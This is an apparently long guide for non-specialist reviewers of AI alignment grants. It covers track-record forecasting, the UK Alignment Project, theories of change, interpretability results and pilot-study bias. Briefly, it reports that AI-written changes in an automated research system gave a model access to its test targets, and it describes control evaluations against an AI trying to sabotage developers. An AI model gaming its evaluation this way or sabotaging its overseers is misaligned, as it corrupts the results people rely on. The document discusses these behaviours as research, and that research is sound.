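Forecasts of whole careers can look far better than they are. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, tested a model that used a scientist's h-index and a few other simple measures. For prominent physicists and biologists, it accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the h-index 15 years later. But the h-index can never fall, so the future figure includes the present one. Suppose that the yearly gains are random and independent, with the same average and spread every year. The correlation between the h-index after t years and the h-index d years later is then:

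√(t / (t + d))

Even assuming that a researcher's past doesn't predict future gains, the correlation with the h-index five years later is 0.87 for someone 15 years into a career and 0.61 for someone three years in. When Penner and colleagues predicted the gains instead of the total, the model did much worse. An applicant with 40 papers will have at least 40 in five years, whatever the grant achieves, so a grant reviewer can also mistake a predictable total for evidence of future gains.

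*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, concludes that forecasts based on track records have almost no reliability for early-career researchers. That conclusion is stronger than the detailed results justify. When Penner and colleagues predicted gains, accuracy didn't fall steadily as careers got shorter, but it was lower for people in their first two years of publishing. Many applicants for alignment grants are at that stage.

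### Funding people instead of projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and thought the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, almost certain to fail. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He instead put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed. A funder who trusted Capecchi would have done better than one who trusted the reviewers' opinion of his project, but we hear much less about scientists who ignored good advice and failed.

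Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for more systematic evidence in *Incentives and Creativity*, a study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that they introduce with Capecchi's story. The institute is a private organisation that says it funds "people, not projects". It typically appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years. NIH's standard grants usually last three to five years and pay for a specified project.

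The study compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed NIH money. It gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the appointed scientists. By its preferred estimates, appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 per cent. The appointed scientists also published about 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. One would expect people who take larger risks to have more hits and more flops. The benefits took four or five years to appear.

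The institute didn't choose people at random, and its judges may have spotted promise that the statistical adjustment missed. It also gave the researchers it chose a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. More importantly for a reviewer, both groups were chosen for their records and promise, so Azoulay and colleagues tested how to fund outstanding people, not whether a track record is a good way to find them. Their results support giving a proven researcher time and freedom, but they don't show how much proof a funder should require.

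One of the institute's selection criteria was an important paper that the candidate had written without their former supervisor. Non-specialist reviewers can easily apply the same test by checking a list of publications, and it helps separate the applicant's ability from the supervisor's.

### Records in a young field

Many alignment applicants would fail that test through no fault of their own. Someone who finished a training programme last year may have one paper, written with a mentor who chose the question. The paper is good evidence that the applicant can complete a project under supervision, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a good project themselves. Waiting for a longer record is also a problem, because the five years that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute allows a scientist are longer than many alignment careers so far, and AI systems may change completely in that time.

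Alignment funders could run their own cut-off studies. ARM Fund already averages its managers' scores and applies a threshold, so it could follow up the applicants who fell just short. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one, a funder would need about 90 applicants on each side of the threshold. Detecting a difference between rates of 18 and 20 per cent with the same probability would take about 6,000 on each side, so several funders would probably have to pool their records over many years.

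Counting papers also works less well in a field where much of the work appears outside papers. In early 2016, MIRI's best recent result, logical induction, was unpublished, so a reviewer with a list of MIRI's papers would have missed it. Other researchers publish mainly on internet forums, where a lay reviewer can easily find their posts but has no settled measure of influence like citations. Posts may get votes and comments for clear writing or popular opinions. It is better to ask a specialist which post changed what they work on, and how.

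Senior people from other fields present the opposite problem, because they have long records of doing something else. How far such a record counts depends on how well success in the old field predicts success in the new one. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, the expected performance is:

correlation × past record

Suppose the correlation between track record and performance in alignment research is 0.3 for people arriving from physics and 0.6 for people already in alignment. Then a physicist whose record is two standard deviations above the average in physics and an alignment researcher whose record is one above the average in alignment would both be expected to perform 0.6 standard deviations above average. Nobody appears to have measured either correlation. The correlation for physicists is probably higher for work that closely resembles physics and lower for work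 that depends on judging which problems matter for safety. To assess that judgment, a reviewer has to rely more on the proposal than on the CV.

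## The UK Alignment Project: judging a theory of change

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. It invited people from other fields, who have little track record in alignment, to apply for grants. Governments, companies and philanthropists had contributed more than £15 million, and most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million.

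### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards, for projects in eight countries, in February 2026. By then, new backers had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

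Applicants began with a short expression of interest. They had 500 words for the problem and their approach to it, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget, and they listed five earlier pieces of work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria:

- **Relevance:** the proposal defines a problem that matters to the fund's research priorities.
- **Feasibility:** the method is realistic for the time and money available.
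- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- **Actionability:** the project has tangible outputs and "pathways for impact", meaning that somebody could apply the findings.
- **Team:** the applicants have the skills, record and resources to deliver.

The theory of change falls under relevance and actionability. A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so an excellent team could not make up for research that nobody would use. This rule also lets small errors accumulate. If reviewers pass a deserving proposal on each criterion 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will pass it on all five only 77 per cent of the time.

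At least 94 per cent of rejections came at the first stage, which used a short form rather than a full proposal. Of the shortlisted applicants, 59 per cent received a grant. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist, although reviewers could start sooner on early applications. Reading 800 forms once, at 20 minutes each, would take one person about seven working weeks.

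### Why the sponsors stayed off the panel

The institute assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped refine the theory of change, the plan and the budget. The timetable allowed four weeks for this, though UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives three as typical. Sponsors commented on methods and risks and checked the application before submission. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals without the sponsors' involvement.

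UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed, and would be judging their own advice. Sponsors would also have favoured their own applicants, so grants might have gone to the proposals with the most persuasive sponsors rather than those with the best research.

The panel was only partly independent, because sponsors had also reviewed the expressions of interest and helped shape the proposals the panel read. The separation also meant that the panel could miss what sponsors had learned from watching applicants respond to objections, which may not be clear from the final text. A funder could keep some of that knowledge by letting the panel ask sponsors factual questions, but not ask for their recommendations.

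Coaching also makes the theory of change a weaker proxy. A missing step in the first draft suggests that the applicant hadn't thought of it. Once sponsors point out such gaps, every final proposal may have a complete chain, including those from applicants who would never have noticed the gap themselves. A non-specialist should therefore read the theory of change before anyone helps to rewrite it.

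UK AISI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as one of the fund's expert advisers, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. This raises a separate question about independence. The institute says the advisers guide the fund's research focus, which is a different job from choosing grants, and it promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Several members of the team that ran the fund, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have left to start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. The institute has not publicly linked their departure to the change in plans.

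### One project in five steps

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant to make AI training more predictable. They work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training. These adjustments are meant to reduce the model's loss, a measure of its errors. Many different parameter settings can give a low loss, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach.

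Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD). An ordinary optimiser behaves like a ball that rolls downhill and loses speed to friction. ECD behaves more like a snowball that gets heavier, and so slower, as the loss falls, while its total energy stays the same. If the snowball explores widely enough, physics gives the probability density of finding it at any setting Θ:

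p(Θ) ∝ (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

Here F(Θ) is the loss, F₀ is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, d is the number of parameters, and η is a positive number that the researchers choose. If ηd were 8, halving the gap between F(Θ) and F₀ would make the density 16 times as high.

The project's theory of change has roughly five steps:

| Step | What a non-specialist can ask | What a specialist has to judge |
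|---|---|---|
| 1. ECD reaches solutions with predictable probabilities | Will the team compare its predictions with repeated training runs? | Whether the theory's conditions hold in a real network |
| 2. ECD trains large models as well as other optimisers do | How large a model has the team trained, and how large is the next? | Whether the comparison with other optimisers is fair |
| 3. Researchers can steer ECD towards aligned models | How will they tell an aligned model from a misaligned one? | Whether that test works |
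| 4. AI companies adopt ECD | Which companies would use it, and why? | How much of their training process they would have to change |
| 5. The resulting systems are safer | Would ECD also help a company that cares only about cost? | Whether later training would undo the benefit |

There is early evidence for the second step. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) explains why ECD had done badly on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Parts of a transformer can rotate without changing its output, and ECD wasted energy on these rotations. When the researchers added fixed random values that give each part a preferred direction, ECD became competitive with SOAP, one of the best existing optimisers, on a model with 124 million parameters. They left larger models to future work, and the grant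 is meant to pay for tests at a more meaningful scale.

#### Is a step missing?

The third step has a gap that a careful lay reader could find. UK AISI describes the hope of steering training toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", but its short description doesn't explain how anyone would tell the two apart. In the formula, the density depends only on the loss, so an aligned model and one that merely behaves well during training get the same density if their losses are equal. Researchers would have to add some measure of alignment to the loss, or show that aligned solutions take up more of the space of possible settings. The full proposal may do this, and a non-specialist can ask how, but will need a specialist to judge the answer.

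#### Who would use the result?

The likely users are companies that train large models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the fund's backers, so the institute could ask them whether they would use ECD. They might want it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as saving memory. For a model with N parameters, ECD stores about 2N extra numbers during training, while leading optimisers store about 3N. This makes adoption more likely, but companies could adopt ECD without becoming any safer. Silverstein and colleagues gave faster AI progress as a reason to study transformers and how to train them. A lay reader can notice that the paper is mostly about efficiency and ask what the grant adds for safety.

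#### What finding would stop the work?

The applicants might agree to stop if ECD performs much worse than other optimisers on a model ten times as large, or if repeated training runs don't follow the predicted distribution. A specialist has to judge whether these are fair tests, but anyone can check whether the proposal names a result, a threshold and a date. An applicant who can't think of any disappointing result probably hasn't connected the research to its purpose.

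The Alignment Project had some ways to do this. It paid grants monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, and sponsors typically held monthly calls with the researchers. But milestones usually track whether a team has done what it promised. A team can finish every experiment on time even as the results show that the third step is impossible, so the funder also needs to ask at each milestone whether the rest of the chain is still plausible.

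### How likely steps make an unlikely chain

A theory of change succeeds only if every step does. The probability of the whole chain is therefore a product:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The product falls quickly, even when each step is likely:

| Chance of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
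| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 6% |

Slight optimism about each step compounds into a large error. A reviewer who gives each step in a five-step chain an 80 per cent chance of success, when 70 would be right, will overestimate the whole chain's chance by a factor of about two.

Suppose, for illustration, that the five steps for ECD have chances of 80, 60, 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The chance that all five hold is then about 5 per cent. Raising the weakest step from 30 to 60 per cent would double that chance, while raising the strongest from 80 to 90 would increase it by only an eighth. A reviewer with one hour of a specialist's time should spend it on the weakest step, here the one about steering.

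The order of the tests also matters. Suppose a test of steering on small models costs £100,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of success, while a test of ECD on large models costs £400,000 and has a 60 per cent chance. If the team stops at the first failure, starting with steering costs £220,000 on average, compared with £460,000 for starting with ECD. Researchers often prefer to begin with the part they know best, so reviewers can ask why the most doubtful test doesn't come first.

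This arithmetic can also mislead. Reviewers must estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, or the product will be too small. Companies are unlikely to adopt ECD as it stands, but they are much more likely to adopt a version that had already worked on large models and made them easier to steer. Reviewers can also make a plan look hopeless by splitting it into enough steps, a mistake that Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. Chains also leave out other routes to success, since a better understanding of optimisers might help in ways the applicants never mentioned.

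A proposal with a 5 per cent chance of success can still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. A funder can support many such projects, and Resolution describes its own research as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, though any one might succeed. With 60 independent projects, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent. But the projects may all depend on the same step, such as companies being willing to adopt the methods they produce. If that step has a 50 per cent chance, and each project has a separate 10 per cent chance of producing a usable method, each project still has a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 50 per cent, and adding more projects cannot raise it above 50 per cent. Reviewers can find a shared weak step by comparing the theories of change across the whole portfolio,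 which requires little technical knowledge.

### Writing the theory of change in advance

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, divided the work differently in its call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million over five months, mainly for work in 21 research areas that its staff had chosen with technical advisors. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. The call put a star beside the funder's favourite areas and a dagger beside three areas where the funder would set a high bar.

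Open Philanthropy's guide to these areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains for each one why the problem matters, what a proposal must contain, what would be nice to have, and which projects the funder would like to see. For example, a "control evaluation" tests whether developers could use an AI system safely even if it were trying to sabotage them. A proposal for one had to include realistic tasks that gave the system a chance to do harm, a team that designs safeguards, and an opposing team that tries to get past them. A non-specialist could check that all three were present without being able to design any of them.

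The funder's specialists had already worked out much of the theory of change. They decided once why control evaluations might reduce risk, and reviewers could reuse that decision for every proposal in the area. Reviewers who check for the same three items should also agree more often than reviewers who each estimate a project's importance from scratch.

Some criteria still required expertise to apply. For example, proposals on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules) had to focus on cases where the model competently pursues a bad goal rather than making a mistake. Open Philanthropy conceded that there was "no bright line" between the two. A proposal can also meet every criterion and still contain a flawed experiment.

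The main drawback of such a list is that it leaves some research out. The funder described its areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and didn't claim that they were the most important. It marked entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems with a dagger. It was willing to fund some work outside the list, but gave priority to proposals within it. The engineer who wants to train a model on a flawed reward would have fitted fairly well, since one area covered models that trick people into giving them high scores. The mathematician's theorem about debate had no obvious place, although the call lists debate as something to test experimentally. One of the Alignment Project's grants, in which the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, had no obvious place either.

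The Alignment Project had research priorities too, but UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The two funders therefore complemented each other to some extent. If every funder used the same list of priorities, an error in it would affect the whole field, and proposals that might have exposed the error would go unfunded.

### Can reviewers score expected impact?

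Reviewers can check whether a chain is complete more easily than they can estimate how much good would come of it. In Forscher and colleagues' experiment with NIH applications, ratings of significance would have needed 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.05 for one reviewer and 0.13 to 0.15 for three. Under the standard model, the average of three reviewers' ratings could correlate with any outcome at no more than 0.35 to 0.39. Agreement would be higher across a full pool, because these applications were all fairly strong, but a non-specialist shouldn't rank good proposals by one expert's opinion of their importance.

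The NeurIPS reviewers' guesses about major impact predicted citations somewhat better than their quality scores did, but citations are a much nearer outcome than a reduction in risk from AI.

For about a decade, British research councils required applicants to write down a theory of change. This statement, called "Pathways to Impact", explained who might benefit from the research and how. UK Research and Innovation, which now oversees the councils, dropped the requirement in March 2020. It wanted to cut paperwork and argued that impact had become a normal part of planning research and no longer needed a separate document. It did not give poor predictions in the statements as the reason, so the decision is weak evidence about whether they worked.

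For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017), Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed academics in Britain and Australia, some of whom admitted exaggerating or inventing the impact they promised in funding applications. Applicants lose little by exaggerating when nobody checks their promises later. The Alignment Project, now backed by UK Research and Innovation among others, asks applicants for "pathways for impact", which gives them the same temptation. Asking them to name someone who would use the research, and whom the reviewer can telephone, makes exaggeration harder.

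A theory of change is probably more useful for finding reasons to doubt a proposal, as Alexander did with some apparent success, than for ranking the proposals that survive.

### Sparse autoencoders

A complete and widely accepted theory of change can still contain a false step. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network. According to Open Philanthropy, sparse autoencoders were by early 2025 the most widely studied way to find the concepts a model represents.

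When a language model reads a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Researchers commonly train it to minimise:

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the strengths of the features used)

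The first term rewards an accurate copy of the original activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature then stands for something a person can recognise, such as a place or a type of error in computer code.

The theory of change was easy to follow. Sparse autoencoders would find features, researchers would work out what they meant, and developers would then use the features that represented deception or harmful intent to catch misbehaviour. There were impressive demonstrations of the first two steps. Researchers could show features that responded to recognisable subjects, and changing a feature could change what the model wrote about.

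In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of the last step. The team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including kinds of requests absent from the detector's training data. It compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after this and other disappointing results.

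A lay reviewer could not have predicted the result, but could have asked what developers would use instead of this method and when the researchers would compare the two. Attractive demonstrations made these questions easy to overlook, because they showed that the features meant something but not that they were more useful than a method that needed fewer resources. This test came about a year and a half after the method became popular, and a funder who had asked for the comparison as an early milestone might have learned the answer sooner.

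The result doesn't rule out other uses for sparse autoencoders. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it detects, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. A funder can still support work on that basis, but this is a different theory of change and needs its own test.

Open Philanthropy was already cautious in its call, which opened some weeks before DeepMind's report. It noted that interpretability methods had seldom beaten methods that ignore a model's internals, and asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders for finding features. Specialists who write the criteria in advance can pass on a doubt like this to every reviewer at once, but they can pass on their assumptions too. One of the example projects elsewhere in the guide involved using a sparse autoencoder to improve safety training.

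### An early result from the fund

One project supported by the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving has tested another popular theory of change, the one behind alignment midtraining. In this method, developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before teaching it to act as an assistant. They hope the model will absorb general principles and apply them in situations that the later training doesn't cover.

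In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trading runs. They trained one group of models first on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

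They also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, so it helped, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues concluded that there was not enough public evidence to say confidently that midtraining solves the central difficulties of alignment. They cautioned that AI companies may use better versions of the method.

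A finding like this should change a funder's estimate of one step in a chain, and a non-specialist can understand it from the percentages. A casual demonstration would not have revealed it, because both versions of the model knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about equally often when the researchers asked about them in ordinary conversation.

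## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

The studies of NIH scores could not show how rejected applications would have turned out. Three computer scientists at Stanford avoided this problem in two experiments. They had reviewers score written research ideas, then paid other researchers to carry out a random selection of them, regardless of their scores.

### Scores on paper

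For the first experiment, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) recruited 49 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Each expert received $300 and spent an average of 5.5 hours writing one proposal for a new way of prompting a language model, on a topic such as safety, bias or factual accuracy. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics from the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the source from the prose.

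Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each and scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. They rated the AI system's ideas as more novel than the experts' (5.64 against 4.84). The experts may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers apparently gave little weight to feasibility when they scored ideas overall. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores for excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so a narrow range of scores doesn't explain the low correlation.

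The reviewers also agreed very little about the ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. They matched 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the same measure, agreement among reviewers of finished papers was 66 per cent at NeurIPS in 2021 and 72 per cent at ICLR in 2024. Part of the gap is probably because the ideas had no results to judge, though papers submitted to a conference may also differ more in quality than these ideas did.

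### A hundred hours later

In the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the experts' ideas and 24 of the AI system's. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 researchers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

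| Average score | Experts' ideas, on paper | Experts' ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures before researchers carried them out, and lower on all four afterward. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell more than the experts' did, but with only 43 projects, the experts' final lead could be due to chance.

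Chance in the draw of ideas may also have exaggerated the fall. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first experiment. The experts' ideas in the draw had scored 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the experts' ideas. If those differences were only noise in the first reviews, they would account for about 0.75 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' falls in effectiveness, leaving more than half of it unexplained.

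Funders have more reason to worry about the results within each group. An idea's overall score on paper correlated only weakly with its overall score after it was carried out, at 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. The experts' ideas kept almost the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so the first reviewers were about right on the group as a whole but could tell little about which of its ideas would do well.

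These correlations are imprecise. With 19 ideas, an observed figure of 0.16 is compatible with a true one as high as 0.57. Noise in the reviews also pulls the figure towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the average scores before and after. If both were 0.4, a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.4. The researchers who carried out the ideas also differed in skill, which adds noise. The experiment is good evidence that scores given before the ideas were carried out were a poor guide to results, but it can't show that they were worthless. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence. When five specialists voted on which of two published ideas had performed better, the majority was right for 49 per cent of 45 pairs.

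### What reviewers noticed too late

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that an idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments worked, but that they might well not work. A single score doesn't show this reasoning, so a funder could instead ask each reviewer for two numbers: the chance that the method works and the value of the result if it does.

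Reviewers of the finished projects usually began with the results, but they also noticed faults that didn't depend on the results. They complained that a team had compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, used different measures from everyone else in the area, or built something very expensive to run. Most of these faults were visible in the original plans, or would have been if someone had asked. A non-specialist can ask an applicant to name the strongest existing method, the measure other researchers use and the cost of each run, then send the answers to a referee.

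Some ideas also weren't carried out as planned. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others called for evaluations by recruited people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The promised native speakers had been a main reason one of these ideas scored high on excitement. Removing the six ideas from the analysis didn't change its conclusions.

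All the ideas concerned prompting, which needs little equipment, and the AI ideas came from a model that newer ones have since surpassed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested newer models and found a similar pattern. In blind expert review, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The blinding was imperfect. Reviewers flagged 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, though they also flagged 39 per cent of the human papers. Good presentation is therefore weak evidence that a project will succeed.

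### Why promising pilots shrink

An applicant who has already tried part of an idea can replace some of this guesswork with early results, but funders mostly see the favorable ones.

Suppose 90 teams each test a different training method on a small model, and every method really cuts the model's rate of deception by 2 percentage points. Because the tests are small, suppose each also adds a random error of −6, 0 or +6 points to the measured change, with equal probability. About thirty teams will find that deception rose by 4 points, about thirty that it fell by 2, and about thirty that it fell by 8. If only the last group applies for grants, every proposal the funder sees will report a cut of 8 points. When these teams repeat their tests, the average cut will be about 2 points, even though they all reported their first results accurately.

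Real methods differ in quality, so a better pilot result does usually mean a somewhat better method. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a method's true effect is:

m + s(x − m)

Here x is the pilot result, m is the average true effect of methods of this kind, and s is the share of the variation in pilot results that comes from real differences between methods. In the example s is 0, so the best estimate is 2 whatever the pilot result. If s were 0.3, a pilot result of 8 would imply a true effect of about 3.8. A funder won't know s exactly, but s is larger when the pilot is larger. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* describes similar formal methods for discounting the early results of drug trials.

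Psychologists face the same problem. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, considers a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is typical in psychology. A team that tests ten people under two conditions has a 24 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. With so few people, only a measured effect of about 0.72 or more is significant, so every team that gets a significant result will report an effect at least about 1.8 times its true size. Brysbaert calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes, but useful for finding out whether a procedure works.

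Medical researchers have compared many pilot studies with the larger trials that followed. von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, analysed 47 such pairs, on programmes against smoking, heavy drinking, violence and sexually transmitted infections. Even where the pilot had no obvious advantage in its design, the effect was 51 to 67 per cent smaller in the larger trial. Researchers seldom run a large trial after a disappointing pilot, so the pilots in these pairs probably had unusually good results, as do the pilots reported in grant applications.

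Many pilots have advantages that a larger trial can't keep. In *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020) examined 39 pairs of pilots and larger trials on childhood obesity. In 19 of them, the difficulty was who delivered the programme. For example, specialists might run the pilot and ordinary teachers the larger trial. In alignment, the inventor of a method may spend weeks adjusting it by hand for one model, so a funder can ask who else has made it work.

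The amount of shrinkage varies. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found that odds ratios in small trials that came out before the first large trial of the same treatment were about 19 per cent too favourable. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, which compared smaller trials with very large ones, found a gap of only about 5 per cent for the main outcome. A reviewer should therefore expect some shrinkage, but not the same amount in every field.

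The missing pilots are also hard to find. According to *The mysterious case of the disappearing pilot study*, nearly half of the preliminary health studies presented at conferences are never published. In AI research, pilots take so little time that many failed ones are never even presented. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and gave a separate AI system at most 45 minutes on one machine to carry out each. An applicant who ran 50 independent tests of useless methods at this speed would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one result that passed the usual 5 per cent test of significance. The most useful question about an impressive early result is therefore how many other things the applicant tried.

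### Who can afford early results

Critics argue that requiring early results favours safe work. In *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, one successful applicant said that "you practically have to have half the grant done" before receiving the money. *Ten Simple Rules for Getting Grants* says there is some truth in this, and that when money is short, reviewers won't support science they find too speculative. A researcher who follows this advice will propose the next step of a project that already works.

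The other objection is that somebody has to pay for the pilot. *Fund behavioral science like the frameworks we endorse* argues that early-career researchers often have less preliminary data than established ones, and quotes a scientist who thinks preliminary work makes inequalities between institutions permanent. These are mostly applicants' opinions, which don't measure how many good projects funders lose. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means early results and track record are not independent proxies. In the Dutch competition, narrow winners, unlike narrow losers, could use the first grant to produce early results for the second application.

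The requirement may also make the pilots worse. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues suggest that researchers, knowingly or not, design pilots that are likely to produce favorable results because they need compelling data for the next application.

### Checking an early alignment result

A non-specialist can't tell whether an experiment was well designed, but can check whether the applicant took four ordinary precautions.

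An early result needs a baseline, meaning something to compare it with. *A Review of Perspectives on the Use of Randomization* gives an estimate that 60 per cent of cancer treatments that looked promising in early trials without a comparison group failed to prove superior in later trials that had one. The choice of baseline matters too. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out AI-written ideas automatically. It cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes, using the program it started from, to 19.7 minutes. The best human entry in a public contest on the same task took under 2.1 minutes, which makes the improvement look much less impressive. The researchers reported that figure, but an applicant might not, so a reviewer can ask for the best result anyone has achieved as well as the applicant's starting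 point.

The applicant should also have set aside some test data before starting and not used it until the end. Otherwise a method can score well because someone adjusted it to fit the test. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, several AI-written changes gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers then locked the evaluation code so the system couldn't change it. A lay reviewer can ask who controlled the test data and how many times the team looked at the score.

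Released code lets other people check for such errors. A funder who can't read the code can still check whether it exists and has instructions, and can pay someone to run it. But running the same code again will reproduce its mistakes. Kanke reran the evaluation of every experiment on a fresh machine and still needed separate auditors to judge whether the code tested what it was meant to test.

Replication by another team is the strongest of the four checks, especially if the second team writes its own code and uses a different model. It also addresses selection bias, because the second team's errors are unrelated to the first team's reasons for applying.

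A finding can pass all these checks and still not mean what its authors think. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a language model knows even when its answers are false. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activations. They then trained a probe to turn these activations into a probability that the answer is true. Nobody told the probe which answers were correct. It only had to make this quantity small:

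(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the probabilities of the two opposite answers, p₁ and p₂, to add up to 1, as they should if one is true and the other false. The second stops the probe from assigning every answer a probability of 50 per cent. Across ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. The team used a baseline and separate test questions, and released its code.

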